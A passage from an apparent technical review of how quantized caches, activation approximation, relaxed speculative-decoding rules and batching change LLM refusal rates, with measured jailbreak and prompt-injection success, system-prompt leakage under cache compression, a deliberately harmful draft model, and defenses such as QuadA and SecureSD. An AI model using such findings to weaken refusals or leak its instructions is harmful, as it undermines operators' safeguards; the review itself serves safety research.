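Some quantizers rotate the vectors before rounding, which spreads outliers across channels. At 2 bits, rotation cut the share of refusals lost from 91.7% to zero in Gemma-2-9B but raised it from 80.2% to 92.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. These results fit the models' PCRs of 100% and 54.5%, respectively, although Qwen was already incoherent at 2 bits.

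The rest of the evidence for the three-way classification is weaker. None of the eleven models fell into the outlier-as-safety category, which requires a PCR below 30%; the lowest PCR was 50%. Xu and colleagues interpret Qwen2.5-7B as the closest to that category, but its PCR rose to 74.2% when they used all its AdvBench refusals. In that larger test, rounding only its outlier channels flipped 16.1% of refusals, while rounding only the other channels flipped 75.1%. Gemma's PCR of 100% is based on only three flips.

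PCR also predicts the size of an improvement poorly. KIVI, a published quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale, prevented 96.8% of Gemma's lost refusals at 2 bits but only 22.1% of DeepSeek-7B's, despite DeepSeek's PCR of 87.5%. PCR always predicted the right direction, as Xu and colleagues emphasize, but KIVI never increased the loss of refusals in any model, so guessing that finer scales would help would have done as well.

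They also measured the rounding error along the refusal direction in two models. This error was 8.2 times as large in Qwen2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, but Qwen's total error was also 4.5 times as large. As a share of total error, the error along the refusal direction was less than twice as large in Qwen as in Mistral.

### Repairing the cache without training

The repairs work better than the theory behind them. Xu and colleagues keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits, give each group of 64 channels its own scale, or do both. Finding a suitable repair takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and no training. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench refusals lost before and after the repair.

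| Model and cache | Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | Groups of 64 | 91.8 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | Groups of 64 | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | Groups of 64 | 15.2 | 7.3 |

The repairs prevented about 97% of the loss in the first two models and about half in Mistral-7B. Groups of 64 also eliminated the loss on 200 new requests in OLMo-2-7B, a model not used to develop the method.

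Keeping some of the cache's layers at 16 bits takes more memory than Xu and colleagues report. Their 7% overhead for Qwen2.5-7B is the share of layers kept at 16 bits (2 of 28). Each of those layers takes four times as much memory as a 4-bit layer, so the whole cache grows by about 21%. For Phi-3.5-mini, keeping 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits triples the size of the 3-bit cache, to an average of 9.1 bits per number. A plain 8-bit cache would be smaller, and it lost only 0.6% of refusals.

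Keeping only the keys at high precision is another option for some models. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding only the keys to 4 bits removed 92.2% of refusals, while rounding only the values removed 0.6%. In Mistral-7B, rounding the keys removed 11.6% and rounding the values removed 8.8%, so both would need to stay at high precision.

A system prompt (the text an operator places before the conversation) that told the model to refuse harmful requests also helped. It reduced Mistral-7B's loss at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B still lost 79.9%.

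### Discarding parts of the cache

When software discards cache entries instead of rounding them, the model can stop following some of the instructions in its system prompt. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods of discarding entries on a Llama 3 model and a Qwen2.5 model. The system prompts contained a task instruction and an instruction not to reveal the prompt. As compression increased, the models often kept following the task instruction but revealed the prompt when asked. Several of the methods had discarded far more of the confidentiality instruction than of the task instruction. Reversing the order of the two instructions protected the confidentiality instruction better but made the models worse at following the task instruction.

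This experiment tested obedience to a written rule, and trained refusal may behave differently. Discarding cache entries can even make a model safer. *AnchorKV* (2026) describes an earlier defense, RobustKV, which typically drops the 20% of entries that receive the least attention. In a successful jailbreak prompt, these often include the entries for the harmful request, so the model no longer has access to it. The defense may fail against jailbreaks in which the request receives more attention.

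### Approximating other activations

*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied seven techniques that approximate activations other than those in the cache. Four replace complicated functions with polynomials, which makes it practical to run a model on encrypted text. One sets small activations to zero so that the software can skip the matching weights. The other two, SmoothQuant and OmniQuant, round activations to fewer bits. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, with the weights kept at 16 bits.

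| Approximation | Harmful replies (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 8.05 |
| 10% of activations set to zero | 5.0 | 8.05 |
| 25% set to zero | 28.9 | 8.09 |
| 50% set to zero | 57.1 | 8.57 |
| OmniQuant, 8 bits | 33.5 | 9.85 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 41.9 | 9.56 |
| SmoothQuant, 4 bits | 55.2 | 10.35 |
| Polynomials, mildest (BumbleBee) | 20.6 | 11.28 |
| Polynomials, most damaging (Iron) | 58.1 | 43.74 |

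Setting a quarter of the activations to zero barely changed perplexity but produced harmful replies to more than a quarter of the requests. This is much clearer evidence of a silent failure than Mistral-7B's flips, because the rate of harmful replies itself rose. The 8-bit results are harder to accept without replication, because 8-bit weights had little effect on refusal in Kaya's and Kadadekar's tests, and an 8-bit cache eliminated only 0.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals. SmoothQuant raised perplexity by 19%, which suggests that its rounding did unusual damage here.

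Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to the activations of ten models and searched for the amount that produced the highest rate of harmful replies, so the rates reported here are worst cases. Llama-3.1-8B's rate reached 69.2%, but its perplexity nearly doubled, so their description of almost no loss of usefulness is too generous for that model. The description fits other models better. Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 1.3% to 56.7% while its perplexity went from 7.84 to 7.91, and Qwen2.5-32B's rose from zero to 37.5% with a similarly small change in perplexity.

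Noise in the first few layers caused nearly all the damage. For the cache, Xu and colleagues found that the most sensitive layer varied by model. It was the first layer in Qwen2.5-7B but near the middle in Phi-3.5-mini. Zhang and colleagues also found that noise made the first-layer activations for harmful prompts overlap with those for harmless ones, which may be why the models stopped recognizing harmful prompts.

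### Training with the noise present

Zhang and colleagues' defense, QuadA, adds noise during DPO training so that the model learns to refuse despite it. For a prompt x with a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, the training minimizes

−E[log s(β · log(π^ε(y_w | x) / π_ref^ε(y_w | x)) − β · log(π^ε(y_l | x) / π_ref^ε(y_l | x)))] − λ · E[cos(a_i, a_j)]

Here s is the logistic function, and ε is the most harmful amount of noise, added only to the sensitive early layers. The last term rewards similarity between the first-layer activations a_i and a_j of different training prompts, to keep harmful prompts clustered together.

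After ordinary DPO on the same data, between 35.6% and 81.2% of replies were harmful under noise, depending on the model. After QuadA, the rate was at most 1.05% in all ten models. QuadA also helped against jailbreak prompts. One published attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 58.4% of the time after ordinary DPO and 0.2% after QuadA.

The result depends heavily on the amount of noise in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained with 10% more noise, rates of harmful output were between 22% and 62%. Such sensitivity would be a serious weakness, because a developer who releases a model can't know which approximation each user will choose. However, QuadA models resisted a wide range of noise levels in other tests. Zhang and colleagues checked usefulness mainly through perplexity, which doesn't measure whether the models also learned to refuse harmless requests.

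## Does speculative decoding let the draft model's behavior through?

Speculative decoding, unlike a compressed cache, is supposed to leave the output distribution unchanged, even though a weaker draft model can write most of the tokens. The standard acceptance rule keeps the draft model's behavior out of the output. Some systems relax this rule to save more time, which can let that behavior through.

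The worry is reasonable because draft models are often much easier to jailbreak than target models. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 jailbreak prompts on a common pair of models. The target, Llama-3.1-8B, resisted 91.5% of them, but the draft, Llama-3.2-1B, resisted only 10.5%.

Speculative decoding saves time because a large model spends much of each step reading its weights from memory. The large model can score several of the draft model's proposed tokens in one pass, so checking five takes little longer than writing one. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times as fast this way.

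### Why the standard rule is exact

Let p(x) be the probability that the target gives to token x, and q(x) the probability that the draft gives to it, both after any temperature and truncation. The draft proposes a token x, and the software accepts it with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

If the software rejects x, it discards the later proposals too and draws a replacement from the normalized positive part of p − q:

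max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ_u max(0, p(u) − q(u))

We can prove that the output follows p by adding the probabilities of the two ways to output a token x. The draft model proposes x and the software accepts it with probability q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). Let β be the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens, which is the chance that the software accepts a proposal. It rejects with probability 1 − β. The denominator above also equals 1 − β, because max(0, p − q) = p − min(p, q) and p sums to 1. The two cancel, so x is output as a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). Adding this to the probability of acceptance, min(p(x), q(x)), gives p(x).

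The proof holds for any q. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the proof by induction from single tokens to whole replies.

Suppose the opening token decides between refusal and compliance, the target refuses 90% of the time, and the draft refuses 20% of the time.

| Draft proposes | Probability | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
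| Compliance | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Suppose the draft model refuses with probability 0.2 and complies with probability 0.8, while the target model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. The software accepts every refusal the draft proposes, but accepts a compliant proposal with probability 0.1 / 0.8, or one time in eight. It replaces each rejected proposal with a refusal, because only refusal is more likely under the target than under the draft. Accepted refusals contribute 0.2 and replacements contribute 0.7, so the total refusal rate is 0.9, exactly the target's rate.

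A badly aligned draft model therefore slows generation but doesn't make the output less safe. If the software accepted 30% of proposals at every position, as it does here, and the draft proposed five tokens at a time, each pass of the target would yield 1.4 tokens on average. With an acceptance rate of 95%, it would yield 5.3.

The rule is simpler under greedy decoding. The software accepts a proposed token only if it is the target model's top token, and otherwise uses the top token instead (*Lossless but Not Free*, 2026).

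### A hostile draft at temperature zero

In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar tested whether this guarantee holds in real software. The main experiment used vLLM with greedy decoding and three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models. It produced 16,783 outputs on prompts covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. Kadadekar generated another 48,072 outputs to test other draft models, random seeds, number formats and a larger target model.

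In the harshest test, Kadadekar trained a draft toward harmful answers by running DPO on a preference dataset with reversed labels. On its own, this draft refused 2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 93% for the normal draft. But when each drafted for Llama-3.2-3B, the final text was identical, byte for byte, on all 4,006 outputs. A draft compressed to 4 bits with GPTQ also made no difference. This follows from the greedy rule, so the result is mainly a check for bugs in vLLM, as Kadadekar acknowledges.

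The main experiment also compared speculative decoding with the target model running alone. Of 2,859 pairs of outputs, 267 (9.34%) differed. Kadadekar attributes these differences to rounding, and only 10 of them changed the safety label.

Kadadekar used two criteria for equivalence on each task. A statistical test had to rule out a difference of 3 percentage points or more between the two rates, and a measure of effect size, Cohen's h, had to be below 0.1 in absolute value:

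h = 2 · arcsin(√p₁) − 2 · arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. An h of 0.1 is a difference of about 5 points when the rates are near 50%, and about 3 points when they are near 90%. Kadadekar chose the cutoff after seeing the data, but the largest h for AdvBench refusal was 0.024, so a stricter cutoff would have led to the same conclusion. That value came from a change of number format, which moved one model's refusal rate from 79% to 78%. The AdvBench refusal rate did not change in any comparison that kept the format fixed.

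In the main experiment, 25 of 27 statistical tests passed. The other two compared capability rates that were both at the ceiling, where the statistical test does not work. The matching texts are better evidence than the rates, because a single comparison of rates could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 7 or 8 points.

The run with the 70-billion-parameter model is much weaker evidence. Llama-3.1-70B, with an 8-billion-parameter draft model, refused 83.9% of AdvBench requests. Kadadekar never ran the 70B model without the draft, so this run can't show whether the draft changed anything. The reported confidence interval of 80.9% to 86.4% is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if all 700 outputs were independent, when they came from running 100 prompts seven times each. With 100 independent outputs, the interval would be roughly 76% to 90%.

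Kadadekar did not test sampling above temperature zero. The proof covers it, but the software might not match the proof. According to vLLM's *rejection_sampler* documentation, the code strictly follows the algorithm of Leviathan and colleagues. In April 2026, however, a contributor, bedeks (2026), proposed a fix, *Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection*, because one setting had been running without the draft's probabilities. A greedy test can't catch this kind of error because the greedy rule doesn't use those probabilities. A test at a higher temperature would need many samples per prompt, because even two correct runs would produce different texts.

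### What relaxed rules would let through

The standard rule rejects many tokens that would have been good, which limits the speedup. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) notes that many practical systems use greedy, relaxed or tree-based acceptance instead of matching the target's distribution exactly. For example, Modular's *SpeculativeConfig* has an option for relaxed acceptance while a model is reasoning, though it is off by default.

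Typical acceptance is one of the best-known relaxed rules. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Medusa*, accept a proposed token x if

p(x) > min(ε, δ · exp(−H(p)))

H(p) is the entropy of the target's distribution, which is higher when the target is less certain, and ε and δ are thresholds. The rule does not use the draft's probability q(x), so it cannot correct for a draft that proposes a token too often. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that, for a single draft sequence, the output follows the draft's distribution restricted to the tokens that pass the threshold.

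In the example above, the target gives compliance a probability of 0.1. If the threshold is 0.09, both tokens pass, and the system complies 80% of the time, as often as the draft does. If the threshold is 0.11, only refusal passes, so the system never complies. Cai and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.01 to 0.25 in steps of 0.01. With δ set to the square root of ε, nine of those 25 settings would accept the compliance token in this example.

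Other relaxed rules do less damage here. Lenience replaces p(x)/q(x) with p(x)/(ℓ·q(x)), for some ℓ between 0 and 1, which caps each token's probability at p(x)/ℓ. Interpolation verifies proposals against a weighted average of the two models' distributions. The table illustrates the rules by applying each one to the same invented numbers.

| Acceptance rule | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10 |
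| Lenience, ℓ = 0.5 | 20 |
| Interpolation, equal weights | 45 |
| Typical acceptance, threshold 0.09 | 80 |
| Typical acceptance, threshold 0.11 | 0 |

Medusa itself is safer than the 80% suggests. It always takes the first token of each step from the target's greedy choice, so in this example the reply would open with a refusal. It also uses extra output layers on the target instead of a separate draft model, and their proposals are less likely to differ this sharply from the target's choices. The example better describes a system that applies the same threshold to every token from an independent draft model.

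Kadadekar also reports testing typical acceptance and finding no effect. That tells us little, because at temperature zero typical acceptance becomes greedy decoding. It is also doubtful that the experiment used typical acceptance at all, because bedeks wanted to supply the vLLM setting in question with the draft model's probabilities, which typical acceptance doesn't need.

### What relaxed rules do in practice

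Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured six relaxed acceptance rules, not including Medusa's. They also used greedy decoding, but even then these rules can produce different output from the target model alone. For example, MARS accepts a draft token that is the target's second choice if its logit is close enough to the top one.

They varied each rule's settings from cautious to aggressive and reported how much of the target's advantage over the draft survived:

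retention = (score − draft's score) / (target's score − draft's score)

The table shows their average retention converted back into percentage scores. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that the model is processing for someone else.

| Target and test | Target alone | Standard rule | Relaxed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, jailbreaks resisted | 89.5 | 90.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, injections resisted | 82.0 | 75.3 | 58.3 |
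| Qwen3-8B, coding | 85.4 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, math | 93.0 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks resisted | 91.5 | 84.1 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, injections resisted | 83.0 | 81.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 70.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 82.0 | 81.0 | 78.5 |

The first two columns of numbers should match because the standard rule is exact. They differ by about 7 points in two rows, which roughly indicates the noise from rounding and the judge. The relaxed rules lowered resistance to attacks by another 17 to 18 points, but lowered coding and math scores by only about 3. An operator who checked only coding and math would probably miss the drop in resistance.

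This contrast arises partly because the targets had more to lose in resisting attacks, where they outscored the drafts by 70 to 81 points, compared with 27 to 46 points in coding and math. The larger gap doesn't fully explain the contrast, because average retention was also lower for resisting attacks (68% to 78%) than for coding and math (81% to 93%).

These averages include aggressive settings that an operator might never choose, and results varied a lot between rules. MARS retained 99% of Qwen3-8B's advantage in resisting jailbreaks. SpecCascade retained 57%, and about 41% of the jailbreaks succeeded under it. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* places SpecCascade in the same family as typical acceptance, so typical acceptance also looks risky in systems that use it with a separate draft model.

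Zhang, Wang and colleagues trace the damage to the start of the reply. They prove that the change in a score is at most

Σ_t D_t · I_t

where D_t is the largest distance between the system's distribution and the target's at position t, and I_t is the most that the choice of token there can change the expected score. In their measurements, D_t was largest for the first few tokens. The choice of those tokens also mattered more for resisting attacks, as Qi and colleagues' work on shallow alignment would suggest.

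Their remedy, SecureSD, applies the standard rule at the start of the reply and shifts to the relaxed rule later. It reduced attack success rates by up to 92.4% while keeping 99.8% of the speedup. This seems worthwhile for anyone who wants a relaxed rule, since the standard rule covers only a small part of a long reply.

Tree-based systems such as EAGLE-3 propose several alternative continuations at once, and the target checks them all in one pass. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* combined EAGLE-3 with typical acceptance on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on a math benchmark was 69.8%, compared with 76.1% when the same truncation was part of ordinary sampling from the target. Typical acceptance also scored below plain EAGLE-3 on all four of the paper's benchmarks. As the draft approaches the target, the distortion shrinks to zero with a single draft sequence but not with a tree.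 None of the four benchmarks measures safety, and Kadadekar didn't test trees, so the effect of trees on refusal is unknown.

### Using the draft to make the target safer

A draft model's influence can also be useful. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to recover from harmful openings and used it as the draft for larger models without that training. Their method tracks how often the draft's tokens are accepted. Frequent rejection suggests a harmful request, and the method then gives the small model's predictions more weight (80% in the Llama-2 experiments).

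When a reply began with 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate for Llama-2-13B fell from 32.4% to 5.5%. The time per token also fell by 29%. Over-refusal hardly changed in Llama-2-7B, rising from 20.0% to 20.8% on XSTest. The main drawback was a loss of capability. Llama-2-13B's score on grade-school math problems fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, because the small model is bad at math and still influences ordinary answers.

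## Do batching and numerical differences between training and serving matter?

Batching very rarely changes whether a model refuses. In the most detailed tests, it changed a model's behavior in roughly one or two cases per thousand. Rounding differences like those caused by batching can do much more damage during reinforcement learning, where they repeat over many updates and can make training collapse.

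### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a 2025 blog post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to register next to 10^20, so it disappears before the subtraction.

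Most values inside a language model are sums of thousands of products. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, explain that a GPU may split such a sum into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel, and combine the results. The GPU program that computes the sum, called a kernel, uses the fastest split for the amount of work it has. The order of the additions therefore depends on the kernel, the hardware and the batch size.

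The same prompt may share a batch with three others in the morning and thirty in the afternoon, depending on server load. According to the Thinking Machines post quoted by Willison (2025), this variation in load is the main reason nearly all language model services give inconsistent answers. The post rejects the more common explanation that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order.

These numerical differences are tiny and change the model's choice of token only when two tokens are nearly tied. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again under ordinary load, and compared the 512-token replies. The two replies typically matched for hundreds of tokens, then quickly diverged. Because models usually decide whether to refuse in the first few tokens, most of these divergences should come too late to affect refusal.

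### How often does batching change a refusal?

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) first ran three chat models with 1 to 3 billion weights on the same prompts in batches of different sizes, using greedy decoding. Batching changed 0.51% of the labels on safety prompts and 0.14% on capability prompts. This initial result suggested that refusal was unusually fragile.

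Kadadekar read 63 replies whose labels had apparently changed and found a real change of behavior in only 17. In most of the others, the model had refused in different words and the automatic scorer had misread one of the refusals. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for capability. Only one person reviewed the replies, so the corrected rate is approximate.

A larger test with 15 models found no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than capability. Labels on safety prompts changed 0.94 times as often as those on capability prompts. Of the 240 changes between refusal and compliance, 159 were toward refusal. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, but the type of alignment training did not explain the differences.

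The best predictor of how often batching changed a model's safety labels was how often it changed the model's text at all (correlation 0.91). Part of this correlation is automatic, since a label can change only if the text does. The larger test also relied on pattern matching without manual review, so rewording alone may have changed some labels. Even so, counting changed texts requires no judge and is an easy way to find models that need a closer look.

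Kadadekar also tested whether the other requests in a batch matter. There was no detectable overall effect, but the test could detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points, about thirty times the corrected rate above. Of the 31 replies that flipped, 28 went from safe to unsafe. This raises some concern, although the flips came from three test conditions and the same prompts may have flipped in more than one. Server records confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

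The clearest result comes from a test of the cause, in which Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first test and reran them on one type of GPU. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 labels flipped and 25 texts changed, but neither labels nor texts changed with its batch-invariant kernels, which always add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For these models and this software, differences in the order of additions evidently caused the flips.

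Quantization is a much larger concern, as Kadadekar also concludes. In the earlier audit, refusal rates fell by tens of percentage points in some quantized builds. However, all of these batching tests used greedy decoding, and the kernel test covered only three small models.

### When one engine samples and another trains

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating replies and updating the weights. Developers usually run the two steps in different software, because programs such as vLLM generate text quickly but can't compute the updates. The two programs load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

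Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, distinguish two harms. Let π be the policy as the training engine computes it and μ the policy as the inference engine computes it. In the notation used earlier, μ is T(π), where T includes only numerical differences. To increase the expected reward R under π, training should follow the gradient

E[R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)], with y drawn from π

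In practice, the replies come from μ. This biases the gradient, because replies that the inference engine produces too often have too much influence on the update.

The other harm is a deployment gap. Training optimizes the weights for reward under π, but users receive replies from μ, and the best weights for π may not be the best for μ. Correcting the gradient doesn't close this gap, because the corrected gradient still improves π.

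### A format with more precision

Qi, Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch between training and serving mainly to BF16, the 16-bit number format that most developers use for training. BF16 uses 8 bits for a number's scale and 7 for its digits. The older FP16 format uses 5 and 10, so it covers a narrower range but is eight times as precise. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258; in FP16, both give 258.

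Switching both the training and inference engines to FP16 made the mismatch over whole replies about 24 times smaller. To test whether this helped training, Qi, Liu and colleagues chose 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should be able to reach nearly 100% accuracy on these problems.

| Method | Best training accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
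|---|---|---|
| BF16, ordinary GRPO | 73 or 84, then collapse | – |
| BF16, best correction | 95 | 34 |
| FP16 | 99 | 39 |

The two figures for ordinary GRPO come from two training programs. AIME is a mathematics competition whose problems were not in the training set. Running only the inference engine at 32 bits also prevented collapse but made generation nearly three times slower.

Qi, Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between 34% and 39% to the deployment gap. That is plausible, but the best BF16 correction also learned slowly because its gradients were noisy, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would score the same weights in both engines.

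### Where the mismatch arises

In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested whether the mismatch alone can make a training run fail. They built an inference engine, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. The vLLM run improved at first, but its reward on held-out problems later fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached 0.534.

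Training a smaller model also gave more direct evidence of a deployment gap. An update should raise the probability of tokens from replies that scored above average and lower it for tokens from the rest. Early in training, 17.3% of token probabilities moved the wrong way with vLLM, while none did with VeXact.

One source of the mismatch between training and serving is that the two engines can round in different places. Software can run a model's operations one at a time, rounding each result to 16 bits, or compile several into one kernel that keeps the intermediate results at 32 bits. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) tried all four combinations of compiled and uncompiled engines. Training was stable when both engines used the same mode and collapsed when they used different ones.

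Ke and colleagues then made the training engine round in the same places as the inference engine, but only in the part of the network that encodes each token's position. This prevented collapse in all four of the Qwen-family models they trained and added at most about 2% to the time for each training computation. Yet the mismatch at fixed weights fell by only 3% to 22% in the three models where they measured the effect. The average size of the mismatch is therefore a poor guide to whether training will collapse.

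In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical difference can also make the training and serving engines send a token to different experts. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that these routing mismatches cause most of the rare large differences between engines, while rounding explains most of the small ones.

Training and inference can also differ because some systems, to save time, let the inference engine keep generating with earlier weights while training continues. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the resulting policy lag from the numerical discrepancy. When the inference engine used 8-bit rounding, the numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout training, while the lag grew a hundredfold because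 every update moved the trained weights further from the old ones.

### What importance sampling repairs

The usual correction for the biased gradient is importance sampling, which multiplies each sample's contribution by π/μ. Suppose the training engine gives a refusal a probability of 60%, but the inference engine produces one 50% of the time. Each refusal then gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 and each compliant reply a weight of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The weighted shares are 60% and 40%, which match the training engine's probabilities.

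The method becomes unstable when the two engines give the same token very different probabilities. If the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the inference engine gives it 0.001, the token appears on average once in a thousand samples and then gets a weight of 100. Developers therefore often cap the weight, typically at 2. The cap reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias, since this token now has a fiftieth of the influence it should have.

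A fixed cap also treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. Yu and colleagues show that

π/μ = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

where p is the token's probability in the training engine and ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds. If the odds differ by a factor of two, the weight is 1.01 for a token with p = 0.99 but 1.9 for one with p = 0.1. Yu and colleagues cap exp(ε) instead of the weight itself. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks after training three mixture-of-experts models.

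| Model | No correction | FP16 | Uncapped weights | Cap on exp(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 31.0 | 31.0 | 32.5 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8 | 36.1 | 35.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.9 |

FP16 barely helped here, whereas Qi, Liu and colleagues found clear gains, including on a base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. This may be because the uncorrected runs in this table still finished above their starting accuracy, so there was no collapse for FP16 to prevent. Higher precision also doesn't guarantee that both engines select the same experts.

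When Zhong and colleagues combined two corrections, capping the weights of individual tokens and discarding whole replies on which the engines disagreed too much, the training reward stayed close to that of VeXact. But they needed VeXact as a reference to tell whether their thresholds were good, and discarding replies wastes useful data.

Importance sampling corrects less well for old weights than for low-precision inference. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles, where it reached 46.5% accuracy without a mismatch. With an 8-bit inference engine, accuracy was 26.4% without correction, 43.2% with importance sampling, and 46.5% with score centering, which subtracts the part of the update that would remain even if every reply earned the same reward. When the inference engine instead kept its initial weights throughout training, accuracy was only 20.9% with importance sampling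 and 12.2% with score centering.

In a larger model, importance sampling failed once a few heavily weighted tokens dominated the update. Li and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. Training went wrong at the step where this number fell below half the batch size. They therefore copy the current weights to the inference engine at that point.

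These gradient corrections don't remove the mismatch between training and deployment. Matching the training and serving engines does, but only for users who run the same software at the same precision. Compressing a downloaded model to 4 bits introduces a new mismatch, so some developers train in the precision they will use for serving.

### Does this affect safety training?

All five studies trained models on mathematics or arithmetic puzzles and measured reward, accuracy and stability. None measured refusal, so any conclusion about safety training is an inference.

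A collapse is probably less dangerous than a deployment gap in a run that otherwise looks healthy, because developers would notice a collapse before release. The gap is likely to be small, however. With both engines in BF16, Ke and colleagues measured a difference of 0.0004 to 0.0007 nats per token. On a similar measure, the figure for Kaya's standard 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B was 0.038, or 50 to 100 times as large. The mismatch also accumulates over long replies, so it should affect refusals less, since they are usually short.

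This conclusion is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, where the average can hide rare but large disagreements. One of these on the first token of a reply could change whether the model refuses. Developers could check for this by measuring refusal rates in both the training and serving engines after safety training.

### Should servers give the same answer every time?

Batch-invariant kernels allow identical output on every run, and the Thinking Machines post argues that inconsistent output is a bug to fix. Identical output makes bugs easier to trace, experiments easier to repeat and reinforcement learning more stable. It would also let a safety evaluator reproduce a harmful reply exactly.

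The main drawback of deterministic inference is that it is slower. Gond and colleagues found that deterministic mode in SGLang reduced throughput by 24% to 36% on large sets of requests. In one test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed repeatable output, throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

The alternative, LLM-42, is structured like speculative decoding. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks them in blocks of fixed size so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the software discards it and everything after it, and continues from the checked version. Only requests that need repeatable output go through the check. In the test with 11 requests, throughput was 911 tokens per second, so lost throughput is a weaker objection when few requests need determinism.

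*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) objects to deterministic inference itself, arguing that showing one fixed reply per prompt hides rare failures. The statistical point is correct. If a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt 1% of the time, greedy decoding will usually show only a refusal, while 100 random samples have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful reply.

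But this is an argument against testing only with greedy decoding, and their experiments compare greedy decoding with repeated sampling, not ordinary kernels with batch-invariant ones. The choice of kernel is separate from the choice of decoding method. SGLang's deterministic mode supports random sampling and returns the same reply whenever the prompt and random seed are the same. An evaluator can therefore try hundreds of seeds to find rare failures and then reproduce each one exactly.

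Joshi and colleagues also warn that determinism makes an exploit work reliably once someone has found it. This is a fair concern for a public service that always uses greedy decoding or a fixed seed. The operator can avoid the problem by sampling with a new seed for each request, and can record each seed for later audits.

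## Do preference-tuned image models keep their gains under another sampler or step count?

Image models keep most of their preference gains when the sampler changes, and models tuned on rough ten-step images do as well as others when they take forty steps. Reducing the number of steps slightly raises the rate of unsafe images. Some methods for removing unsafe content are much less effective on models retrained to need only a few steps.

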